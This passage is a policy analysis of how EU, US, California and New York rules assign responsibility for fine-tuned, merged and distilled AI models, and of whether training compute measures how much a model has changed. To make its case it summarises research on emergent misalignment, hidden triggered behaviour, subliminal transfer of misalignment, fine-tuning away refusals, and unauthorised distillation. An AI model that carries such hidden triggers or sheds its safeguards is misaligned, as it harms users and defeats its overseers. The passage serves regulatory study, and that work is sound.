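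It is less clear whether the annex also changes the result under the one-third test, but it probably does not. Section 3.2 refers to the annex for the meaning of "training compute", so one could argue that merging M with another model brings that model's training into M. The modification in D would then have taken 3×10^25 FLOP, 100% of M's figure, and the maker of D would be the provider of a model with systemic risk. This reading makes some sense, because whatever D gained from its other parent did come from that training. But it would put the heaviest duties in the Act on hobbyists who average two downloaded models, and the annex passage is about a model's cumulative total, not the compute "used for the modification". Under the narrower reading, D is above the systemic-risk line but has no new provider.

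### Who answers for a model below the threshold?

A has the same problem and is a more common case. Its maker is not a provider. M's developer neither made A nor asked anyone to make it, so A is not part of M's lifecycle under section 2.2. On a literal reading of the guidelines, nobody has a provider's duties for A as a separate model.

The Commission's reasons for the threshold give part of the answer. It makes those who modify a model substantially responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will affect systemic risk. This implies that the effects of smaller modifications are foreseeable, and that M's developer should allow for them when it assesses M. If M is open-weight and a fine-tune that takes little compute would remove its safeguards, that is a risk of releasing M. On this view, A has no provider because M's developer has already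 dealt with the risk.

This works better for some duties than for others. M's developer can anticipate that strangers will remove safeguards, but it can't report an incident involving a derivative it has never heard of, and it can't withdraw a derivative once the weights are public. Nobody has to publish a summary of the data that went into A. The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to models classified as having systemic risk, so a fine-tune of an ordinary general-purpose model isn't covered by such an assessment. If A's maker builds it into a product, the Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply, but only to the product.

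There is a clearer gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If an outsider adds 2.2×10^24 FLOP to the earlier example of a model with 8×10^24, the addition is 27.5% of the original compute. That is less than a third, so the outsider does not count as a provider under the indicator. But the total is 1.02×10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that a model trained with that much compute has high-impact capabilities. The original provider never released a model with systemic risk and had no duty to assess one. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

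The Commission could close this gap without new rules by deciding that any modification that brings a model into the systemic-risk class is by definition a significant change in systemic risk, and by treating the one-third compute threshold as only an indicator, which is its formal status. It is also unclear how the rules apply to long chains of modifications, because Section 3.2 refers throughout to "the original model", which could mean either the model that the latest modifier received or the one at the start of the chain.

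### The position since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before that date, a provider that misjudged its own status faced little risk of a penalty from the Commission.

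The rule on modifications did not change immediately when enforcement began. On 25 August 2026, the European Commission's guidelines page still carried the July 2025 text. Section 6 sets no date for a review but provides for one when experience, enforcement, court rulings or changes in technology make it necessary. The Commission may then amend or withdraw the guidelines.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list is particularly useful to modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute. They may not know whether the model is classed as having systemic risk either, and the fallback threshold is a hundred times higher if it is.

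### The US rule on model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled model weights themselves, so for derived models it had to specify which files needed a licence rather than who counted as a provider. It added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

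The count of training operations under 4E091 included pre-training and all later training, with fine-tuning given as an example. M, at 3×10^25 operations, would have been too small to be controlled. If a closed model had taken 2×10^26 operations, every fine-tuned version would have inherited that total and added to it, so further training could never have taken a version out of control. This was true no matter who did the training, whereas under the EU's one-third rule, someone else who does enough further training becomes responsible for the model.

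Fine-tuning could also make a model a controlled item. A closed model trained with 9.5×10^25 operations would have become one after another 5×10^24 operations, about 5% more.

The Bureau also tried to stop developers from evading the controls by switching hardware. Its jurisdiction over foreign-made weights depended on their developers having used advanced chips that were themselves subject to US rules. A developer might therefore have trained a model on such chips and finished it on others to escape that jurisdiction. Under a note in the foreign direct product rule, if the weights were controlled before fine-tuning or quantisation, the hardware used for those later steps made no difference.

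Open-weight models got very different treatment. The entry left out published weights altogether, because the Bureau judged that for the time being their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks. It also recognised that people need to fine-tune open models to make good use of them. Models derived from published weights therefore stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the percentage refers to the original model, a closed derivative of an open model came under control only when both of these conditions held, where C is the open model's training compute and x the additional training:

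C + x ≥ 10^26

x > the higher of 2.5×10^25 and C ÷ 4

Suppose C is 9×10^25 and a company adds 2×10^25. The total passes 10^26, but the addition is under 2.5×10^25, so the company could keep the resulting model secret and export it without a licence under this entry. If C is 4×10^26, the allowance is 10^26, which is as much training as would bring a new closed model under control.

The rule gives the fixed allowance as 2×10^25 in its explanatory part but 2.5×10^25 in the entry itself. It is also unclear what the 25% is measured against, because the note refers to training operations in general, which the rule defines to include the later training. If the base is the combined total, the 25% equals a third of the original operations, the same as the EU's percentage. But the fixed allowance would then have no effect, since a quarter of any total above 10^26 is at least 2.5×10^25. Elsewhere in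 the rule, the Bureau let approved foreign data centres fine-tune controlled models up to 25% of the operations "of the original AI model", which also supports measuring from the original.

The entry had no provision for merges. However, the Bureau said in a note on models trained on other models' outputs that nobody should count the same training operation twice. The EU annex lacks this principle for merges of models with a common ancestor.

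Nobody had to apply any of this before the rule's repeal, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that this announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau has more recently focused on hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips and for data centres that rent them to Chinese companies.

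### Two California bills

California's legislature has tried two ways of dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the people who modify it. The first, SB 1047, would have given derived models their own legal category, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy of such a model, a copy altered by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become its developer. For an original trained with just over 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning threshold was about 30%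 of the original training compute, close to the figure the Commission chose a year later. Because the threshold was a fixed number, it would have been only 3% for an original trained with 10^27 operations.

SB 1047 also addressed who is responsible for a derivative below the threshold, a question the EU guidelines only partly answer. The original developer would have remained responsible, and would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. Someone would therefore have been responsible for A. But developers who published weights would also have been partly responsible for the work of strangers they could not supervise or stop. How fair that is depends on how foreseeable the strangers' changes are, and it is very foreseeable that someone will remove an open model's safeguards.

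SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no separate category for derivatives, but the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. As under 4E091, a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

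The statute defines frontier developers more narrowly than frontier models. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 standard. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with a small fraction of that compute does not qualify, even though the resulting model's total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. This resembles the EU's position on A, but California's threshold is far higher. Someone who added 40% to the training compute of a 10^26-operation model would be a provider in the EU but would have no duties as a frontier developer in California.

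SB 53 goes further for the original developer than the EU's idea of a single continuous model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, make most of the changes, and they set their own criteria, which they must explain in their published safety frameworks.

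## Does training compute show how much a model has changed?

The European Commission expects a model to "display a significant change" once the compute used to modify it reaches the one-third threshold. This rule makes sense only if smaller modifications usually change a model's behaviour less, and the Commission's guidelines cite no experiments to support that assumption. They call compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and defend it largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

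For ordinary fine-tuning, the relative threshold is in effect a limit on the ratio of new training data to old. The Commission chose this ratio to treat large and small models alike, but does not explain why it should reflect how much a model has changed. Suppose two models each have M's 500 billion parameters, but one was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. An outsider could train the first on up to 3.3 trillion more tokens before becoming a provider, but the second on only 0.67 trillion. A model trained on more data may be harder to change, but checking that requires a measure of change that doesn't depend on compute.

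### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed two such measures in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They wrote as outside experts, and the study does not state the Commission's position.

The study first sorts alterations by whether they can change a model's behaviour. Storing the weights in another file format, moving the model to different chips or computing the same results by a faster method cannot change it. Better prompts, scaffolds and new ways of sampling answers may improve performance, but they do not change the model itself. Fine-tuning, distillation, deliberately removing knowledge, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantisation (rounding the weights) can change behaviour. According to the study, training compute cannot measure the effect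 of quantisation because rounding involves no training, and the only relevant metric is how coarse the rounding is.

The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer starts with a capability profile, a short list of numbers for the level a model reaches in each of four broad cognitive domains. Testers find the levels by giving the model tasks of known difficulty. The distance between two profiles is then the sum of the absolute differences, which mathematicians call the L1 distance:

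d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the altered model's. Suppose M's profile is (4, 3, 5, 2). One developer raises the first level to 5, and another raises the second level of the resulting model to 4, which gives (5, 4, 5, 2). Each step has a distance of 1, and the distance from M to the final model is 2, the sum of the steps. Straight-line distance would give √2, about 1.4. A measure that took only the largest single difference would give 1, so a chain of developers could each raise a different capability by one level without the total exceeding 1.

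The steps add up in this way as long as no capability moves back. If a third developer returned the second level to 3, the three steps would sum to 3 but the distance from M would drop to 1. The distance should drop when one developer undoes another's work, and total compute cannot show that. A profile also helps later developers, who may not know what the earlier ones did, because they can test their own model and compare it with M's profile if somebody has published one.

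The other measure compares individual answers. CAPA, short for chance adjusted probability agreement, uses multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would show anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products for all the options. They then average over the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, it is:

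expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

When testers can see only the chosen answers, they count each choice as a probability of 1. Suppose M and a derivative each answer eight of ten four-option questions correctly. They are both right on seven, make the same mistake on one, and differ on the other two. The observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653, so CAPA is 0.147 ÷ 0.347 ≈ 0.42. A CAPA of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what independent models would show. Because the two models have the same score, a capability profile might show no change.

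When CAPA uses full probabilities, a model compared with an exact copy of itself scores 1 only if it is always certain. Suppose M gives the correct option 80% on every question and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with its copy is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 0.653. The expected agreement is the same, so CAPA is 0. A regulator would need to compare a derivative's score against M with M's score against itself, or use only the models' chosen answers, which carry less information.

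Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, since a narrow set would miss most of a model's behaviour and a set broad enough to cover it would be impractical. Regulators could also use a capability profile to decide whether a model is general-purpose. But these profiles have a serious gap for safety purposes. If the maker of A trains away M's refusals, A can still do exactly what M could do, so the distance between their profiles is zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) but leave the details to future work. L1 distance also ignores direction, so a model that lost two levels of skill is as far from M as one that gained two.

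Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They say this is a policy choice and requires data on how many models each candidate threshold would cover. They don't endorse compute as a proxy either. Other possible proxies include cost and the amount and variety of data, and they argue that linking any of these to behaviour requires experiments. They propose altering a range of models by the same method in varying amounts, measuring how much the models' profiles change, and setting a threshold for a proxy only if it predicts that change. They expect the results to differ between methods, and between adding and removing skills, because adding skills is much harder.

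They also considered whether a developer could predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon. That is awkward for the Commission, whose scheme implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold.

### Large changes from very little training

Evidence against the assumption comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws, then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions 20% of the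 time, while the original model never did. These answers included violent advice, praise of Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the whole dataset was about 3 million tokens. M's developer used 10 trillion, so one pass through a dataset of that size would take 0.00003% of M's training compute, about a millionth of what the one-third rule requires. Another study of the effect, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), reports that a single fine-tuning run on smaller models took between 20 and 75 minutes on one chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the peak speed of that kind of chip at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so a 75-minute run would use at most about 4.5×10^18 FLOP. The lowest threshold in the EU guidelines, which applies when modifiers don't know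 the original compute of an ordinary general-purpose model, is more than 7,000 times higher.

The control experiments are stronger evidence against using compute as a measure of change than the small totals are. When Betley and colleagues trained models in much the same way on secure code, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Nor did it appear when they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching. The runs that caused misbehaviour and those that did not needed similar amounts of compute but produced very different models. In a smaller open model, the secure-code and insecure-code versions began to diverge after about 40 training steps.

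The effect was also much stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1 but nearly absent in weaker models. A relative threshold usually allows more compute on a larger model, yet the more capable models changed most here.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, came close to testing the role of compute directly. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

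Extra training did not explain the result. When the researchers trained on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as they had used for the largest mixture, the model still gave no German answers. They suggest that because every original example contained both the number task and the name, the model could fit them without linking the German to the name. The added examples had the task without the name or the German, and this contrast tied the behaviour to the name.

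German answers are harmless, but the same pattern appeared with examples of cheating on tests. Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions asked under the special instruction that had accompanied the cheating. When only a fifth showed cheating and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate did not change. The effect is modest and was found in a small, 8-billion-parameter model, but it is a problem for direct measurement as well as for compute. Neither a capability profile nor CAPA would detect a behaviour that appears only after a particular name or instruction, unless testers happened to include that trigger.

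### Dangerous skills are harder to add

These experiments changed what models tend to do. They don't show that a small amount of fine-tuning can give a model dangerous skills it lacked, and the best evidence on that question is more reassuring.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability.

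Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model outscored human experts. Much of the improvement came from answering questions instead of refusing them and from better use of a web browser. The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also still scored below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

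The model's cybersecurity skills barely changed. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every version scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this mainly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on good approaches, which OpenAI's earlier training had already tried to correct. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

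A million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 each. If reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, as Epoch AI estimates, those chip-hours provide between 9×10^22 and 3.6×10^23 FLOP. If OpenAI's researchers used a similar amount, they used roughly 20,000 times the compute of the longest misalignment run above, with no measurable gain in hacking ability.

The result is for one model, and a pre-trained model without such training would probably gain far more from the same effort. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the contrast fits the asymmetry that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, in which removing a safeguard takes little compute but adding a hard skill to a well-trained model takes a lot and may fail.

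### When the modification is larger than the original

When the Commission set its threshold in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach that level. By March 2026, at least one commercial product had far exceeded it. Cursor, a programming software company, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president put the base model's share of the total compute at roughly 25%. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original model's, or about nine times the EU threshold. For the later Composer 2.5, built from the same weights, Cursor's *Composer* page gives its own share as 85%, or about 5.7 times the original model's compute.

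Those shares might refer to chip time instead of FLOP, and the two can differ a lot. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. With the least favourable figures, three times the chip time would be 3 × 5 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.43 times the FLOP, which would still put Composer 2 above the threshold.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
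|---|---|---|---|
| Further compute, as a multiple of the original's | 0 | About 3 | About 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software bugs) | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2 on Cursor's own benchmark, which is taken from its engineers' daily work. That is a significant gain, although Cursor had trained Composer 2 for exactly this kind of work. The gain on public tests is less certain. The table gives Kimi's scores as Cursor measured them, but Moonshot reported 73.0% for the same model on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead. Further training with about three times the original compute clearly changed the model, but the compute figure doesn't show where the change was large and where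 it was small.

Composer is part of a wider shift in how developers use training compute. Until late 2024, they spent most of a model's compute on pre-training and little on post-training, which is all the training that comes after it. They have since put far more into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone. Few developers publish how they divide their compute, so Cursor's figures show how far the shift can go but may not be typical.

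This growth will push more modifiers over the one-third threshold, as the Commission expected. It also raises the threshold, because the original developer's post-training counts towards the original compute. If a developer spends 9×10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 10^24 on post-training, a modifier becomes a provider at 3.3×10^24 FLOP. If the developer raises post-training to 9×10^24, the modifier's threshold rises to 6×10^24. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the modifier's fine-tuning would have become less effective.

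Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute with little data, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, because the model makes many attempts at each task and learns from them. Suppose each task description is 100 tokens long and the model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens. Training then processes 320,000 tokens of the model's own output for each 100-token description. A modifier could reach M's threshold of 3.3 trillion tokens with about 10 million tasks, whose descriptions total roughly a billion tokens. A's dataset was about that size, and A used 0.01% of M's compute. The example leaves out any files that come with the tasks, but it weakens the Commission's argument that a modification above the threshold will have used a lot of data.

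### Which purposes compute serves

Compute is a reasonable guide to who did the training. Cursor did most of the training behind Composer 2, and Moonshot could not document that training. If a rule assigns duties to whoever holds the records, using a compute threshold will usually place those duties on the right developer. A large amount of further compute is also a good reason to test a model again, since developers seldom use that much without expecting new abilities.

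A modifier who used little compute probably didn't add hard new skills to an already well-trained model. Low compute is weak evidence of anything else, and it gives no assurance that the safeguards survived or that the model still behaves as its developer intended. To check those, a regulator needs tests of behaviour, such as measuring the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. These tests are much cheaper than a full capability profile, though they too can miss a hidden trigger.

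How much this weakness matters depends on the consequences of a low figure. Under a list that controls dangerous models as items, a derivative with little further training stays on the list. This is cautious, because the derivative probably has all of M's abilities and may have lost M's safeguards. Under the EU's scheme, the same low figure means that the modifier has no provider's duties, so methods that make a model more dangerous with little compute are the least likely to create new obligations. A high figure adds a responsible provider in the EU, but a list that released any model trained past a threshold would release F, however capable it had become. Training compute can therefore justify keeping a derivative on a list of dangerous models, but not removing it.

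## Does a model distilled from a listed model inherit its status?

The EU's one-third test measures further training on M's weights, which student C never had. Its developer trained C, a 10-billion-parameter model, from random initial weights on a trillion tokens that M generated. The case for listing C therefore depends on how closely its answers resemble M's.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

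Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. For a language model, write p(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and q(v) for the student's. Training reduces the quantity

L(soft) = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is smallest when q equals p. A student trained on written answers sees only the token x that the teacher picked, so training reduces

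L(text) = −log q(x)

Suppose M is completing a diagnosis and gives "flu" 70%, "cold" 25% and "pneumonia" 5%. A student trained on the probabilities learns all three figures at once. A student trained on text sees one diagnosis per answer, probably "flu", and sees "pneumonia" in about one answer in twenty. But if M picks tokens according to its own probabilities, the average of L(text) over many answers is exactly L(soft). Both methods therefore train the student towards the same behaviour, but text takes more examples.

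The two methods need different access. Anyone who holds M's weights can calculate the full probabilities, often for more than 100,000 possible tokens at each step. Companies that sell access to a model usually send customers at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and many send none. Customers do receive the text the model generates, so C's developer needed only an account.

A model can also be distilled using the teacher's scores. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from its own answers, and its training may include no text written by the teacher. A rule about models trained on another model's outputs would have to specify whether scores count as outputs.

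### What students acquire

DeepSeek published the best-known figures in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table gives DeepSeek's scores for R1 and four of the distilled models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

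| | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and reached 91% of R1's contest score. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning but without a teacher's answers, and its raw contest score was only 47.0%.

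These results qualify the earlier finding that hard skills take a lot of compute to add. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them was 4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models. A student's developer can add a skill with little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the training needed to produce it. The Qwen models had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics, which probably helped.

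It is less certain how well the skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes scores on the 2025 edition of the contest, held after DeepSeek had released the students. R1 scored 70.0% and the 70-billion-parameter student 56.3%, so the gap grew from 9.8 points to 13.7. Each edition has only 30 questions, so the increase amounts to little more than one question.

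Gudibande and colleagues found a much sharper drop in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples barely covered, the students closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its style more than its knowledge. Those models and datasets were small by current standards, but the explanation still makes sense, since a student can learn only from the answers someone collected. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, likewise describes distillation as a way to keep selected skills, not a leading model's full abilities. If a government listed M for its hacking ability, a student trained on M's invoice-sorting would acquire very little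 of that ability.

A model can pass some traits to another through unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

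The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from them. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in each weight. If the student takes one small step, scaled by α, towards matching the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights move by

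step = α × JᵀJΔ

The overlap between that step and the teacher's own movement is

Δ · step = α × ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so a small step of imitation on any data never moves the student away from a teacher with the same starting weights. The argument fails if their starting weights differ, because the teacher's Δ then has no particular meaning for the student.

C started from random weights, so it is unlikely to have picked up M's hidden traits from text that doesn't display them. A student built on M's own base model is more likely to pick them up, so a rule aimed at hidden loyalties or misalignment has good reason to treat such students more strictly. There is no good reason to do so in a rule aimed at visible skills, since R1's skills passed easily into models built on other base models.

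Students may also lack their teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep them. It offers no experimental evidence, but the argument is plausible because a student learns to refuse mostly from examples of refusals, and whoever selects the examples can leave refusals out.

### How the EU counts compute for C

The European Commission's guidelines count training compute differently for two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP indicator that a model is general-purpose, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's own weights. For the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold, the developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. The compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards either threshold.

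M needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, so a trillion tokens took 2 × (5×10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP.

| | FLOP | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training C | 6×10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| M's writing of the data | 10^24 | No | Yes, unless public |
| Training M | 3×10^25 | No | No |
| C's total | | 6×10^22 | 1.06×10^24 |

C falls below both thresholds. By the first indicator it isn't even a general-purpose model, though the Commission allows exceptions for models below 10^23 FLOP that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A student that learned broadly from M might well qualify for this exception.

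The total includes the compute used to generate answers that C's developer discarded. If M wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating them would take 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 1.006×10^25. C would then be over the systemic-risk threshold, with the same size and amount of training data as before, though it would still have to be a general-purpose model to belong to the class. On a literal reading, the developer could bring the count back down to 6×10^22 by publishing the data. The Commission excludes public data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text, but here the exclusion would lower the developer's count for an act that gives everyone else the material to copy M.

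C's developer may also be unable to do the calculation, because it requires M's parameter count, and developers of closed models often keep that secret.

Status doesn't pass to C because the Commission leaves out the teacher's training compute. For merges, it does count the training of the models that went into them. Counting the teacher's training would put every student of M above 10^25, including the invoice-sorter, and a teacher's compute is a poor guide to what its student can do. R1's smallest student scored 28.9% on the contest where its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. The Commission can still designate an unusually capable student as having systemic risk, but it has to assess that model individually.

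When a student model starts from another developer's open model, as DeepSeek's did, the threshold is one third of the compute used to train that open model. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's fine-tuning used far less than that.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation explicitly in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation. The legislature's text required a compute cost above $5 million for the second category and defined distillation as training a smaller model with capabilities similar or equivalent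 to the larger one's. This definition therefore combined a descent test with a loose capability test.

Suppose M had been large enough to qualify. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% of the peak chip speed used earlier, training C would cost about $96,000. Having M generate the trillion tokens would add about $2.8 million at 20% of peak speed, so C would fall outside the clause even if both costs counted. But if C's developer bought the tokens at $10 per million, they would cost $10 million, and it is unclear whether buying answers would have counted as a compute cost.

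The clause also affected outsiders less than its wording suggests, because duties fell on "large developers". According to Cooley, these were developers that had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total. A company that made only distilled models at $6 million each would have needed to make 17 of them to qualify. The clause was most likely to affect the large laboratories, which, as Anthropic notes, routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

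On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that removed the distillation clause. Most of the changes aligned the Act with California's SB 53, which has no such clause. When the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a distilled model will count as a frontier model only if its own training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations.

Supporters of a distillation clause can point to the R1 students. A compute threshold assumes that dangerous abilities take a lot of compute to create, and distillation lets everyone after the first developer create them with much less. Without a clause, a laboratory could also sell a small copy with most of a frontier model's abilities without publishing a transparency report for it. However, like any descent test, the clause can cover harmless students, and it gives developers a reason not to record where their data came from. New York's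 requirement of similar capabilities answered part of the first objection, but applying it requires a test and a score to define "similar".

### Licences that follow outputs

Some model licences go further than any of these laws. Google's terms of use for Gemma, a family of open-weight models launched in 2024, define "Model Derivatives" to include any model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly covers training on synthetic data generated by Gemma. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on Google's restrictions on use. The terms do not treat Gemma's outputs as derivatives, only the models trained on them in this way.

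Google's wording closely follows the OpenRAIL licences, which the BigScience research project and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used in 2022 to keep use restrictions attached to their models. Both definitions depend on the developer's purpose. C would be a derivative if its developer meant it to perform like its teacher, but a model that absorbed some of the teacher's text from the web by chance would not be. The invoice-sorter is harder to classify because it performs like its teacher on only one task.

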